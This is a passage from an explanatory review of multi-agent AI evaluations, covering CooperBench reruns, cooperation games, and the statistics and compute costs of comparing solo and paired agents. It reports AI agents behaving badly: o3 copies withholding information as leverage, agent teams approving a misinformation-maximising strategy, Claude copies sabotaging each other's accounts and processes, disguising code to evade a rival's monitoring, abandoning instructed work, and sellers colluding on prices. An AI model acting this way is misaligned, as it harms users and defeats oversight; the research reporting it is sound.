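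CooperBench could separate these effects with a few more conditions. Giving both agents both feature descriptions would show how much dividing the information matters. Having a solo agent write each feature on its own branch, then merging the branches with the same software, would show how much of the loss is due to the merge. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) includes a third useful condition, in which agents can see other agents' finished changes. The researchers compare these agents with ones that work from out-of-date code, whose patches may merge cleanly and still fail hidden tests. The difference in results estimates how much up-to-date knowledge of a partner's code helps.

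### The rerun with GPT-5.5

In May 2026, the CooperBench team ran the benchmark again with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. In one set-up, two equal agents could now fetch each other's code through git. In another, a lead agent and a member agent shared a task list and scratchpad. Unlike the equal agents, the lead had to combine both agents' work into a single submission.

| Set-up | Passed | Success rate | Median time |
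|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers with shared git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Solo | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member, full harness | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, without the protocol | 403 of 651 | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

A few tasks are missing from three of the rows. Counting them as failures lowers the full harness's score to 60%, which is still higher than the solo agent's. The section on how many runs a comparison needs covers whether differences of this size could be due to chance.

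The peers trail the solo agent by about 5 points, compared with 20 for GPT-5 in January. The smaller gap may not be due only to the newer model, because the team also changed the harness, gave the agents access to each other's code and used a different rule for merging. The harness alone may matter a lot. On a subset of 50 tasks, the team compared Codex with mini-SWE-agent, a simpler open-source harness, using the same model. The solo agents did about equally well (54% in Codex and 56% in mini-SWE-agent), but the peers succeeded on 50% in Codex and only 42% in mini-SWE-agent, so the gap was 4 points in Codex and 14 in mini-SWE-agent. The exact figures are unreliable with so few tasks, but the difference is a reason not to treat the gap as a property of the model.

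The rerun also makes some of the public claims about CooperBench out of date. In Stanford HAI's article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (1 June 2026), senior author Diyi Yang says that "today's best coding agents lose nearly half their capability" when they share work. That fairly describes the January results, but in the team's own rerun the peers lost less than a tenth.

#### Identical patches

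Access to each other's code brought a new problem. In 32% of the peer runs, the two agents submitted identical patches (files listing each agent's changes). CooperBench calls this over-syncing, where each agent pulls in the other's work and they end up with a solution to only one of the two features. In another 56% of runs, the patches conflicted, so the harness used only the first agent's patch, which CooperBench describes as missing the second feature.

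These two descriptions can't both hold in general. Only 13% of the peer runs merged cleanly. Even if all of those and every identical pair had passed, the pass rate would have been 45%, but it was 51%. So in at least some of the conflicting runs, the first agent's patch must have contained both features, probably because it had already pulled in its partner's work. Some identical patches probably contained both features too, since two perfectly synchronised agents would submit the same complete patch. The success rate of the identical pairs would be needed to determine how harmful over-syncing is.

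The fallback to one agent's patch is also harsher than the January study's merging procedure, which could keep both sides of a conflict. The fallback may account for some of the peers' remaining gap.

#### The lead's extra two minutes

The lead and the member start at the same time. At the median, the member finished its feature after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead worked for another 2 minutes 12 seconds, bringing in the member's patch, combining it with its own work, rerunning the tests and completing the task list. This happened in every task. The peers have no such phase, so their run ends when the slower agent stops. They were therefore 24 seconds faster than the solo agent, but the solo runs took place on a busier machine, so the real saving is smaller.

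This extra phase is probably why the lead and member do better than the peers. The lead and member's patches conflicted even more often than the peers' did (79% of runs, against 56%), but the lead could resolve the conflicts, and many of these runs passed. In a sense the arrangement avoids the coordination problem, because for half of its run the lead is much like a solo agent that has all the code, including a draft of one feature. The lead also gets a second look at the work, and the pair uses more agent time than a solo run, so the 5-point advantage doesn't show that two agents beat one with equal resources.

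In 87% of the full harness's failures, no tests ran because the lead's patch didn't apply or the code couldn't load. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is integrating the features rather than writing them. That is likely, but a solo agent can also submit code that won't load. The same figure for solo failures would show how much of this is due to merging.

#### Which parts of the harness mattered

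To find out which features of the harness helped, the researchers removed them one at a time on 50 tasks. They kept the division into lead and member throughout.

| Removed | Passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 of 50 |
| Task list | 20 of 48 |
| Scratchpad | 15 of 46 |
| MCP (a standard way to connect a model to tools) | 30 of 50 |
| Automatic refresh | 30 of 50 |
| Protocol | 35 of 50 |

Removing the scratchpad lowered the success rate the most. Even if all four missing runs had passed, the total would have been only 19 of 50, below what solo agents usually achieve. Removing the task list also hurt performance. Both features may have helped partly because they let an agent leave information where its partner can look it up later, whereas a message arrives once, perhaps at a bad moment. The results also suggest that having a lead isn't enough, since the lead was still there when the success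 rate fell to a third.

Removing the protocol seemed to help, with four more passes in 50 tasks. On the full benchmark this advantage nearly disappeared (62% against 61%), which suggests that a difference of four tasks in 50 means little. Removing the protocol did save time, because under it the lead spent some of its turns reminding the member to mark items as done.

The team's June follow-up, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), gives more direct evidence about where pairs lose tasks. It again used GPT-5.5, this time with mini-SWE-agent, and looked for features that a solo agent got right but a team broke. This happened in 7 of 28 tasks when the agents worked in parallel and merged their changes, and in none when the second agent started from the first agent's finished code. Working in sequence removes the merge and also lets the second agent see everything the first has done, so the result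 doesn't show how much each change helped. The experiment was also small, with one run per task. On the 14 tasks with the most closely connected features, the sequential team did no better than the solo agent, with each solving 5.

### More than two agents

In January, Khatua and colleagues also tested larger groups on 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were unusually easy, since even the best pairs solved only 28% of the full benchmark. If each extra agent brings an extra feature, success should fall even if the agents don't interfere with each other, because more features have to work. If features succeed independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about an 83% chance for each. Three features would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual fall was steeper, which suggests that the agents did interfere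 with each other.

Part of this happens simply because agents edit the same code at the same time. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), scripted agents all rewrote one file. The first change merged cleanly and every later one conflicted, so 2 agents produced 1 conflict and 32 agents produced 31. A system that warned agents about conflicts made no difference, because the warnings came after the edits. A planner that scheduled the edits beforehand avoided every conflict. Since scripts made the edits, the experiment doesn't measure how well language models would coordinate, but it shows why a group that starts coding before talking will struggle more as it grows.

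Larger teams also did worse outside programming, though the effect was much weaker. *CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 897 simulated household tasks, such as putting away groceries or preparing food with only one knife available. Average success fell from 48.8% with two simulated robots to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed comparatively stable, while the small model InternVL3.5-8B's success rate fell from 16.9% to 7.7%.

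In the main experiment, however, a single model saw what all the robots saw and chose all their actions, so the decline shows that directing four robots is harder than directing two. Chen and colleagues also tested four of the models on 240 tasks with a separate agent controlling each robot, which is closer to a comparison of solo and paired runs. The central planner succeeded on 48.0% of the tasks, separate agents with messages on 39.6%, and separate agents without messages on 36.7%. Messages therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between separate agents and the central planner.

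## Inability, unwillingness and changed conduct in groups

When a pair fails, the agents may have been unable to work together, or they may have been able to but didn't. The CooperBench agent that promised two parameters and delivered one could be an example of either. "Unwilling" here describes only an agent's behaviour, namely withholding help that it could give and that its instructions call for. The distinction matters in practice because a reward for helping does nothing for an agent that doesn't know how to help.

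### A test in which help costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) used a simulated company to separate inability from unwillingness. Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for 20 rounds. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two open tasks, each needing four pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent may request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its copy. A finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, but all agents are instructed to maximise the whole system's revenue.

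The best policy is to ask every holder for what you lack, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Each task takes two rounds, one for the request and one for the submission, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time can finish about 10 × 2 × (20 / 2) = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A script that followed this policy averaged 204.

The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, software asks the listed holders for every missing piece, so a low score should mean that agents aren't sending the pieces. With automatic fulfilment, software answers every request truthfully, so a low score should mean that agents aren't asking or submitting properly. The table shows results as a share of the script's 204 tasks.

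| Model | Normal | Automatic requests | Automatic fulfilment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. Its copies did nearly everything right when software did the sending for them, but barely improved when software did the asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, as its copies sent what others needed but were bad at asking and submitting.

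The agents also wrote private notes before acting. A keyword search found talk of withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first in 39% of o3's notes, and in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no market. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but these notes do match what o3 did.

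The researchers put o3-mini in the same group as o3, but on much weaker evidence. Its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests automatically, which is odd if withholding was its main problem. In normal play, its copies answered 95% of requests and submitted 95% of the tasks they had the pieces for. With automatic requests, these figures fell to 77% and 61%. Only 0.1% of its notes contained the language that was common in o3's. The automatic requests may have given it too many messages to handle, which would be a failure of ability. GPT-5-mini's output also fell, but it answered only 45% of requests even in normal play, so withholding is a more plausible explanation for that model.

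### What helped

The researchers tried three remedies separately: spelling out the three-step policy in the prompt, paying the sender $1,000 for each piece (a tenth of what a task earns), and hiding the other agents' revenues, the public notices and the agent's own earlier notes. The table shows tasks completed.

| Model | Normal | Policy spelled out | Bonus for sending | Less visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
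| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that explicit instructions help agents that lack competence, while a bonus helps agents that lack cooperation. This fits o3, whose output nearly tripled with the bonus. It doesn't fit GPT-5-mini, which did well when software did the sending but gained more from the instructions than from the bonus. This is probably because the instructions also tell agents to send what others ask for, so they would help an agent that could send information but hadn't understood that "cooperate" meant doing so. That misunderstanding is neither inability nor unwillingness. Knowing the policy made little difference for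 Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it seems to have trouble carrying the policy out.

Even a willing agent may not recognise which of its facts matter. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents, using newer models, chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts given to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Answering every request wouldn't have been enough, because no agent knew what to ask for.

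### When a player can gain by defecting

In the maze and in CooperBench, the agents succeed or fail together, so neither can gain by letting the other down. In the simulated company, sending a piece does not change the sender's own revenue. In mixed-motive games, however, a player can gain by defecting, which means taking more for itself at the others' expense.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested models on four such games.

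| Game | Rules | Temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect | A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | Two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus $2 for whoever named it and minus $2 for the other | If both name $5, either could have had $6 by naming $4 |
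| Trust game | One player may invest, and the other may share the returns. Both get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does | The second player gets 20 by keeping everything, and the investor gets 0 |
| Public goods game | Three players each keep 1 point or contribute it. Each contribution pays half a point to all three | Contributing costs 1 point and returns only half a point to the contributor |

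In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors are worse off than two cooperators. The other games lead to the same kind of result, though sometimes the reasoning takes more steps. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, each player has a reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) were each prompted to maximise their own points. In single-shot play, where agents play once and know nothing of each other's past, all the recent models defected almost every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. In some runs, it worked out which action was best for it and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Cooperation can therefore result from poor play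 rather than goodwill, and a failure to help can likewise result from inability.

### Changing the rules instead of the agents

CoopEval's main purpose was to compare rules that make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. The prisoner's dilemma shows how they work.

With repetition, the same two players meet again with 80% probability after each round, so they play five rounds on average. Two players that always cooperate can expect 5 × 2 = 10 points each. A player that defects from the first round, against a partner that responds by defecting in every later round, can expect 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. With reputation, players change partners every round but see how each new partner has behaved.

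With mediation, players may let a third party, the mediator, choose for them. Suppose the mediator cooperates if both players have delegated and defects otherwise. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 points by delegating too, and at most 1 by staying out. With contracts, players agree on payments in advance. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2 points, it keeps only 1 of its 3 points, less than the 2 it would have earned by cooperating. The agents proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves.

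The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| Rules | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single-shot play | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including the record of past partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

In theory, all of these rules can sustain full cooperation among rational players, although universal defection is also stable. The differences therefore depend on how the models interpret the rules. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that a contract states the changed incentives openly, whereas an agent has to interpret a reputation. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies to these versions of the rules. When the researchers simulated a population in which more successful models became more common, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored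 at least 0.99, while single-shot play fell to 0.02.

### Why one score does not predict the other

An agent that defects in single-shot play is following its prompt, since defecting earns it the most points. Its defection is weak evidence of whether it would withhold help from a partner when the prompt sets a shared goal. Agreeing on a route through a maze doesn't require two agents to give anything up for each other, so it is weak evidence that they would. Repeating the same games with an instruction to maximise the joint total would help connect the two kinds of test. A model that then cooperated would have been following instructions in both versions of the games.

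CoopEval includes a case where a model showed one of the two abilities without the other. In the stag hunt, both players do best if both hunt the stag, and neither gains by deserting a partner that hunts it. GPT-5.2 defected in the dilemmas, which is the rational choice under game theory, but it regularly failed to choose the stag. A test with only the four dilemmas would have missed this weakness.

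More cooperation is not always better. In a pricing experiment by Anthropic, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They cooperated well, but their customers would have paid higher prices.

### Do agents behave the same way in a team?

Developers mostly test how one model behaves at a time. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. The researchers, from Anthropic, the Constellation Institute and the MATS research programme, compared single agents with teams of the same model on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics.

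Ten tasks, based on real enforcement actions by US agencies, asked for a consultant's proposal. In one, the client is a regional bank that wants higher profits, a goal the lender Countrywide had pursued through discriminatory lending. In the team, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails, and one agent wrote the proposal. The single agent had to imagine a discussion among the same roles, so the roles alone can't explain a difference between its proposals and the team's. A language model graded each proposal for business value and for agreement with Anthropic's published constitution for Claude.

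The other two tasks were to write software. One was a news recommender that had to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to get more views. The other was a hospital program that had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment cost eight times as much as discharge. For these tasks, the ethics score depended on how many false stories the recommender promoted or how many sepsis cases the hospital program missed.

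The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, single agents refused more often than groups, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals narrows the consultancy gap by only about 22%, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters, who were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, also preferred the single agents' proposals on ethics (0.72 against 0.38).

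Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of work. An agent that only prepares financial projections seldom considers whether the plan is lawful. Agents that did raise concerns got no answer, and the other agents stopped emailing them. A team can thus produce a proposal that some of its members have refused to work on. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a teammate for approval. The teammate had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway.

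These transcripts matter because the scores alone are ambiguous. The software tasks are designed to make the two goals conflict, so a team that is better at attracting views will tend to recommend more false stories even if it is no less careful. Comparing teams with single agents that have equal business scores would show whether the teams were also less careful.

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, although its teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores. The news task is more worrying because the gap stayed the same, even though Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false stories than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams. A developer that tested only single agents would have seen this improvement without learning about the gap.

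The pattern doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores in both conditions, though its developer may not have trained it to follow comparable rules. Teams of GPT-5-mini agents often did worse on the business goal than a single agent because they failed to send emails or formatted them incorrectly.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The teams in that study had a common task, but in an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of a Claude model each had to port the same Python program to a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model.

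All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes, and disguised their own code as a rival's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring would ignore it.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them a Mythos 5 agent first locked the others out and then undid the lockout.

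The experiment has no solo condition, so it doesn't measure a change in conduct the way the team study does. It does reveal behaviour that a solo test would miss, since an agent working alone has nobody to sabotage. It also shows why a truce isn't always what the users wanted. In many truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, however, they held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent favoured measures that would suit Rust, and when it won, the other two abandoned the migrations their instructions called for.

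## How many runs a solo–paired comparison needs

An agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time, even with the same model, prompt and harness. Part of the difference between a solo score and a paired score is therefore chance, and a researcher needs enough runs to estimate how much.

### Why the same agent gets different results

A language model writes one token at a time and usually draws each token at random from several likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how the server groups requests, occasionally change the choice. Every later token is then based on slightly different text.

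Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, traced this in two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the "search" run, the model looked in a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed. In the "check" run, it looked through a whole directory, examined the code more carefully and passed.

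The researchers ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, was usually about 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a lead of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

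Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier, and it can change how well the agent performs. In one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0.

Results on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another. Paired runs probably vary more than solo runs, because the result also depends on when each message arrives.

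### Running both conditions on the same tasks

The choice of tasks also adds chance, since another equally good set might have been easier. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to two students who sit exams in different years. If one scores 50% and the other 60%, the second may just have had an easier exam. The same scores on the same exam are better evidence of a difference between the students.

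Statisticians call a comparison on the same tasks "paired", whether or not any agents work in pairs, so "matched" is a clearer term here. In a matched comparison, only discordant tasks, which one condition passes and the other fails, help to decide which condition is better. Suppose two experiments have 100 tasks each, and in both the solo agent passes 55 tasks and the pair passes 45.

| Experiment | Both pass | Only solo passes | Only pair passes | Both fail |
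|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | 0 | 45 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

If the conditions were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour one as the other. In experiment A, all ten discordant tasks favoured the same condition. The probability of a split at least that uneven arising by chance, called the p-value, is 2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.002. In experiment B, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 would arise by chance about one time in five. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only experiment A shows a significant difference, although the totals are identical.

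This is McNemar's test. With b tasks that only the solo agent passes and c that only the pair passes, one calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and the difference is significant at the 0.05 level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With fewer than about 25 discordant tasks, the exact coin-toss probability is safer.

### Deriving the number of tasks

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. Each task scores +1 if only the first condition passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. If d is the share of discordant tasks and δ is the true difference, the average score is δ and its variance per task is d − δ², or d if there is no true difference.

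For a significant result, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 × √(d/n), where n is the number of tasks. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard deviations higher. Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − δ²))² / δ².

With d = 0.32 and δ = 0.10, this comes to 249 tasks, or 498 runs, because each condition attempts every task. If the two conditions had separate sets of tasks and success rates of 50% and 60%, each would need 388 tasks, for a total of 776 runs.

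The more often the two conditions agree, the fewer tasks the matched design needs. If passing a task in one condition were independent of passing it in the other, half of the tasks would be discordant at these success rates, and the matched design would need 390. Even at 32% discordance, detecting a difference as small as 5 points takes 1,003 tasks, more than CooperBench has.

These figures come from *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026), and the 32% is from one of the paper's own experiments. The share could be quite different in a comparison of solo and paired runs, so it would be wise to estimate it in a small pilot first.

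### More tasks or more runs per task

Once a researcher has used every task in a benchmark, they can still run each task several times and average the results. This reduces the noise between runs but not the noise from which tasks the benchmark happens to include. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through a case where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs cuts it by more than two thirds.

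Repetition often helps more in matched comparisons, where much of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang's example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant difference is 11 points without matching tasks or averaging repeated runs. Either method alone lowers it to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The averaging must be done within each task, because a test that treats three runs of 100 tasks as 300 independent tasks will overstate the certainty of the result.

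For a fixed set of 500 tasks and typical noise, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs 2 full runs to detect a 5-point difference, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. These numbers would be higher if they accounted for the chance involved in which tasks were selected. To save money, *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) repeats each baseline three times and runs most of its modified agents once, assuming that the modifications don't make results more variable. That assumption would be risky for pairs, which have extra sources of noise.

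### Two set-ups that should have behaved alike

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy set out to test two ways of warning an agent about dead ends from an earlier attempt. They used the retail tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers and passes if the shop's database ends up in the right state. Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the agent and the customer, and the agent attempted 100 tasks twice in each set-up. After a failed first attempt, the software stored the last three tool calls for use in the second.

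In the "pull" set-up, the agent got a summary of these failures at the start. In the "intercept" set-up, the software added a warning whenever the agent repeated a stored call. The baseline didn't use the store. On first attempts the store was empty, so all three set-ups should have done about equally well. The researchers compared first attempts across the set-ups, then repeated the whole experiment on the same tasks.

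| Comparison | Original: only first passes / only second passes | Gap | Repeat: only first passes / only second passes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and intercept | 21 / 11 | +10 | 13 / 13 | 0 |
| Pull and intercept | 27 / 9 | +18 | 18 / 21 | −3 |

The 18-point gap vanished when the researchers repeated the experiment. Its original p-value was 0.012 even after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons (three here) because making more comparisons raises the risk of a false positive. The researchers had suspected a side effect of pull's code, which ran on every turn even when there was nothing to add, but they withdrew that explanation after the repeat. Across both experiments, pull led by 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to +15. This doesn't rule out a small effect, but it gives little reason to believe in one.

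With 32 discordant tasks out of 100, chance alone produces gaps with a standard deviation of √32 ≈ 5.7 points, so neither the 10-point gap nor a gap of 0 needs a special explanation.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the range of such gaps a noise floor. For baseline and intercept, the combined 95% interval runs from −2 to +12 points. They note that seven of ten published gains from coordination methods are smaller than 12 points, but warn against treating this as a verdict because those studies used other models, tasks and measures. In their smaller trials, the first-attempt gaps were near 0 on airline tasks and between 3 and 20 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks. These trials had only 30 tasks each, too few to establish a separate noise floor.

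The floor also depends on the number of tasks, which is another reason not to apply it to other studies. With the same 32% discordance but 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation would be 1.8 points instead of 5.7. A gain of 6 points could be solid evidence, even though it is below the floor from an experiment with 100 tasks.

### Scoring coordination only where it could act

The researchers also propose counting only attempts that the coordination method could have influenced. In their experiment, these are second attempts at tasks that both set-ups had failed the first time. In the trial with Sonnet, the pull set-up beat the baseline by 23 points on second attempts. But it had trailed by 17 points on first attempts, when it had no warnings to give, so much of the apparent gain may have been a recovery from bad luck.

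This rule leaves far fewer tasks. When pull was compared with the baseline using Haiku, only 28 tasks remained, and 8 of them were discordant. Pull won 2 of these and lost 6, which is well within chance (p = 0.29). The researchers rightly say this is too little data to detect an effect, not evidence that warnings don't work.

A similar rule for CooperBench would have to use something fixed before the run starts. Counting only runs with many messages between agents would be misleading, because agents may write more when a run is already going badly. It would be better to count only the 77.3% of tasks whose reference solutions conflict.

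### Testing the CooperBench rerun

CooperBench reported only total passes for its May 2026 rerun with GPT-5.5, in which the solo agent passed 362 of 652 tasks. This reference calculated the intervals below from those totals. Because the totals don't show which tasks only one set-up passed, the calculation treats the set-ups as if they had run on separate sets of tasks. The standard error of each difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference.

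| Set-up | Passed | Difference from solo, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peers | 329 of 645 | −4.5 | −9.9 to +0.9 |
| Lead and member, full harness | 390 of 636 | +5.8 | +0.4 to +11.2 |
| The same, with missing runs as failures | 390 of 652 | +4.3 | −1.1 to +9.7 |
| Lead and member, without the protocol | 403 of 651 | +6.4 | +1.0 to +11.7 |

The peers' deficit could be due to chance. The full harness's advantage is just significant, but not if its 16 missing runs count as failures. Excluding them is fair if they stopped for unrelated technical reasons, but it favors the harness if the harness caused the problem. The advantage without the protocol has stronger statistical support, although its p-value of 0.019 would narrowly miss a Bonferroni threshold for three comparisons (0.05 / 3 = 0.017). The two lead-and-member results are less independent than they seem, because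 both are compared with the same solo run. If that run scored low by chance, both advantages are overestimated.

McNemar's test could settle some of these comparisons. It uses only the discordant tasks, which one set-up passed and the other failed. If missing runs count as failures, the full harness passed 28 more tasks than the solo agent. That difference is significant at the 5% level if at most (28 / 1.96)² = 204 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark, were discordant. The peers passed 33 fewer tasks than the solo agent, which is significant if at most 283 tasks, or 43%, were discordant. So the peers may be worse than the solo agent even though the interval in the table includes zero. CooperBench published data files for each set-up, which should make it possible to count the discordant tasks.

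The 50-task experiments are much less precise. Removing the protocol raised the success rate by 8 points, with an interval from about −11 to +27. CooperBench describes its 50-task subset as a minimal one for development, and a subset that small can reveal only large effects. The 29-point loss from removing the scratchpad remains statistically significant after correction for five comparisons, but the 20-point loss from removing the task list does not.

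### Tasks that share features

These calculations all assume that tasks are independent, but CooperBench builds its 652 tasks from only 34 pools of features. Each Jinja pool has ten features, and each of those features appears in nine tasks. If an agent consistently misunderstands `reverse`, it will probably fail all nine, and the calculations will count one misunderstanding as nine independent failures.

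The usual remedy is a clustered standard error. The calculation takes each task's difference between the two conditions and subtracts the average difference. It then adds up these deviations within each pool, squares each pool's total, sums the squares, takes the square root, and divides by the number of tasks. If the deviations within a pool tend to have the same sign, they accumulate instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test, RACE-H.

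Nobody appears to have published this figure for CooperBench. Features that are hard in both conditions would partly cancel out, so the increase might be modest. But an increase of just 8% would make the full harness's 5.8-point lead insignificant, even without counting the missing runs as failures. The 20-point gap that Khatua and colleagues found for GPT-5 in January is 7.7 times its simple standard error, so it would still be significant if clustering tripled that error.

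## Compute costs, and comparison at equal compute

A compute-matched comparison gives the solo agent and the pair, or a larger team, the same total budget, so that neither side can do better just by using more compute. The researcher first has to choose a unit for measuring compute, and two systems with equal budgets in one unit can use very different amounts in another.

### Tokens, money and time

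Output tokens are those a model writes, including any reasoning hidden from the user. A count of all tokens also includes those the model reads. Monetary cost weights the two kinds by price, and providers usually charge several times more for a token written than for a token read. Elapsed time depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Four agents that each work for ten minutes in parallel use forty minutes of agent time but finish in ten. Parallel work is also why the two peers in CooperBench's rerun could finish slightly sooner than the solo agent.

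Conversation takes few output tokens but a great deal of reading. A language model remembers nothing between calls, so the harness has to send it all the earlier messages each time it speaks. In a conversation of T turns with K tokens each, the first speaker reads no messages, the second reads K tokens, the third 2K, and the last (T − 1)K. In total, the agents read

K × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (T − 1)) = K · T(T − 1) / 2

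tokens of earlier messages. For 50 turns of 200 tokens, that is 200 × 50 × 49 / 2 = 245,000 tokens read in order to write 10,000. A conversation twice as long would take about four times as much reading.

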